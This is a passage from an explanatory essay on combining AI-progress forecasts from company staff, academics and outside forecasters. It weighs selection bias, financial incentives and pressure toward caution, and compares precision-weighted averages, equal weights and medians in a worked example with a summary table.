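The combined forecast is also more uncertain than the calculation suggests. With the bias uncertainties included, the combined date of 2041 has a standard deviation of 3.9 years. But academics and staff read the same papers, and if the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 4.8 years while the date stays at 2041. Even 4.8 years is too small, because combining medians leaves out the range each expert gave around their own median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half the variation in the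 forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other half.

### What company staff stand to gain or lose

The listener could also suppose that the staff had ordinary views when they joined, and that owning company shares and feeling loyal to their employer changed what they say. To estimate that shift, she needs to know which way the incentives push, but they push in both directions.

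Company staff who own shares benefit from optimism about AI, since their company is worth more if customers and investors expect its models to improve fast. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including a startup founder who said that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key is "managing investor expectations and showing revenue growth". Others mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities.

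Jacob Coxon described pressure in the other direction when he resigned from Anthropic in September. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, staff's public statements are more cautious than their beliefs, and moving their forecast dates later makes the error worse. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know. But he had just quit in alarm, and people who do that are more likely to remember colleagues who shared their alarm.

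Some incentives discourage company staff from sharing their forecasts or their reasons. Twelve of the 25 researchers told Field and colleagues that companies would keep models that speed up AI research to themselves, to protect their lead. An employee who expects AI to do most jobs by 2029 because of such a model can't give her reason in public, and may prefer to give no date. Former employees aren't always free to talk either. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, so a wish to protect his OpenAI shares doesn't explain why he kept his short timelines.

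Sceptics have also worked at these companies. François Chollet was at Google when he published his case that an intelligence explosion is implausible, and Yann LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. So working for an AI company doesn't stop everyone from voicing doubts, although famous scientists can say things that a junior engineer might not risk saying. Both men have since left to found companies pursuing other approaches to AI, which gives them a commercial reason for the same scepticism.

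Anonymous interviews suggest that much of the staff's optimism is sincere. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity and let them review their quotations, and the lab researchers were nonetheless less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics. Public relations can't explain a difference that people express anonymously, but selection can, and so can their employers' influence on their beliefs. The evidence is limited, since only seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a leading lab at the time, 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and ten of those who did came through personal contacts or recommendations.

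### The same calculation with influenced staff

The evidence from debaters and drug trials supported a shift of about three years, so the listener moves the staff's 2030 to 2033 instead of 2035. Because some incentives push towards later dates, she is less sure of this shift than of the shift from selection, and she gives it a standard deviation of eight years. She leaves the correlation between colleagues' errors at 0.4, because that standard deviation already covers an error that all the staff share through loyalty to their employer.

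The variance of the staff's date rises to 105, and their weight falls from 23% to 16%. To the nearest year, the combined date is still 2041 if she leaves the outsiders' dates unchanged and 2037 if she moves them five years earlier.

If Coxon is right, the staff may say 2030 in public but privately expect 2028. Moving their forecast two years earlier, with the same uncertainty, gives a combined date of 2040 without the correction to outsiders' forecasts and 2036 with it. Selection, influence from shares and influence from caution are very different explanations of the staff's forecasts, but they give combined dates within about a year of one another.

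Corrections to the staff's date would matter more if the outsiders were less reliable. Suppose she were unsure of each outside group's bias by ten years, because none of the outsiders had seen an unreleased model, and unsure of the staff's bias by five years, as in the selection case. The staff would then have almost half the weight, so each year of correction to their date would move the combined forecast by about six months.

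### When equal weights are safer

A simple average of the three group dates gives 2039, one year from the answer with precision weights. With every correction applied, both methods give 2037.

Equal weights do well because small errors in the weights add little uncertainty to the combined forecast. In the selection case, the standard deviation of the combined date is 3.9 years with the best weights and 4.1 with equal ones. The best weights also depend on her having guessed the correlations and bias uncertainties correctly. If academics were much less reliable than she thought, so that the uncertainty about their bias should have been ten years instead of three, the combination that gave them half the weight would have a standard deviation of 6.2 years, compared with 5.2 for the equal average. Plain averages often match or beat weights estimated from past data, which economists call the *forecast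 combination puzzle*.

Equal weights are a bad choice when one group is known to be much worse than another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, scored teams of AI forecasting bots against professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, close to a tie, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. Choosing bots by their record clearly helped, but they answer many questions that come due within months, and nobody has a comparable record on when AI will do most jobs.

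The listener also has to decide whether to give equal weight to people or to groups. If she weights people equally, the average is again about 2039, but a company that persuaded 1,000 staff to answer instead of 50 would pull it down to 2032. Precision weights would barely change, because the extra staff repeat their colleagues' errors. If she weights groups equally, the average depends on how she defines the groups. Splitting the staff into three groups by employer moves it from 2039 to 2035, even if nobody's forecast changes.

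The median of the three group dates is 2040, the academics' date. The median is safest when one group might be wildly wrong and the listener can't tell by how much, because the staff could say 2027 or 2039 without changing it. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other two dates are, and if the middle group is biased, the median has all of that bias.

Simple averages have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Anyone combining forecasts has most reason to look for shared errors in those areas, because neither an average nor a median removes them.

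### Common mistakes

**Discounting only the side one dislikes.** A critic of AI companies who corrects only the staff forecasts gets 2041. An enthusiast who corrects only the outsiders' forecasts gets 2036. Each can defend the correction they made, and the five-year gap comes entirely from the corrections they left out. Outsiders have interests too. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected when the Forecasting Research Institute described superforecasters as "bullish" on AI's ability to forecast. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is more cautious. Good Judgment may well be right about the report, but it has a commercial interest in how soon people expect AI to outperform superforecasters.

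A listener can write down her correction for each group before she looks at the dates. She can also ask whether she would have made a correction of the same size if the same evidence had pointed the other way.

AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, so a listener may want to move their forecast of 2042 earlier to allow for the two years of news since then. If she takes off another five years because researchers underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, she has corrected for the same surprise twice. Panels can also correct themselves. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did, on a ten-level scale that compares AI with earlier technologies. Superforecasters who have learned from their own record need a smaller correction than their old forecasts suggest.

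One piece of evidence can also enter a combined forecast through several groups. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their new dates, and Mowshowitz discusses several other forecasters who revised theirs after reading it. Much of the change in these separate forecasts therefore comes from one METR measurement. The groups also overlap, so one person's forecast can be counted twice. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and now forecasts from outside the company. Paul Christiano, who said in November that there is a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, sits on OpenAI's board, although Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

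Giving the staff zero weight in the illustrative combination moves the date only from 2041 to 2042, but it raises the standard deviation from 3.9 years to 4.4, which is equivalent to discarding nearly a quarter of her evidence. A weight of zero is correct only if the staff would have given the same dates whatever the truth, or if she has no idea how large their bias is. Neither is likely for a group that includes people who build the systems. If the outsiders were as uncertain as in the case with unreleased models, excluding the staff would discard almost half of her evidence.

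### Publishing the result

If the listener publishes only a corrected date, readers can't see the choices behind it. The listener can also publish the uncorrected date, show how each correction changes it, and include the results of the other methods.

| Corrections in the illustrative example | Precision weights | Equal weight for each group | Median of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2039 | 2040 |
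| Staff five years later, for selection | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Staff three years later, for influence | 2041 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Outsiders five years earlier, for their record | 2036 | 2036 | 2035 |
| Staff later for selection, outsiders earlier | 2037 | 2037 | 2035 |
| Staff later for influence, outsiders earlier | 2037 | 2037 | 2035 |

From the second row on, the precision weights allow for uncertainty about each group's bias. The answer varies by three to five years down any column, depending on what she believes about the outsiders, and by at most two years across any row. A reader who accepts Naam's argument about benchmarks can use the second or third row, and one who trusts the outsiders' recent record as a guide can use the last two.

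The table should also give the definition, the number of people in each group, the weights and the dates on which people answered. The dates matter more than they used to. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new data. By November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, less than three months after the team's previous update. If his summer forecast were combined with someone else's autumn one, the two could appear to disagree by three years even if they agreed.
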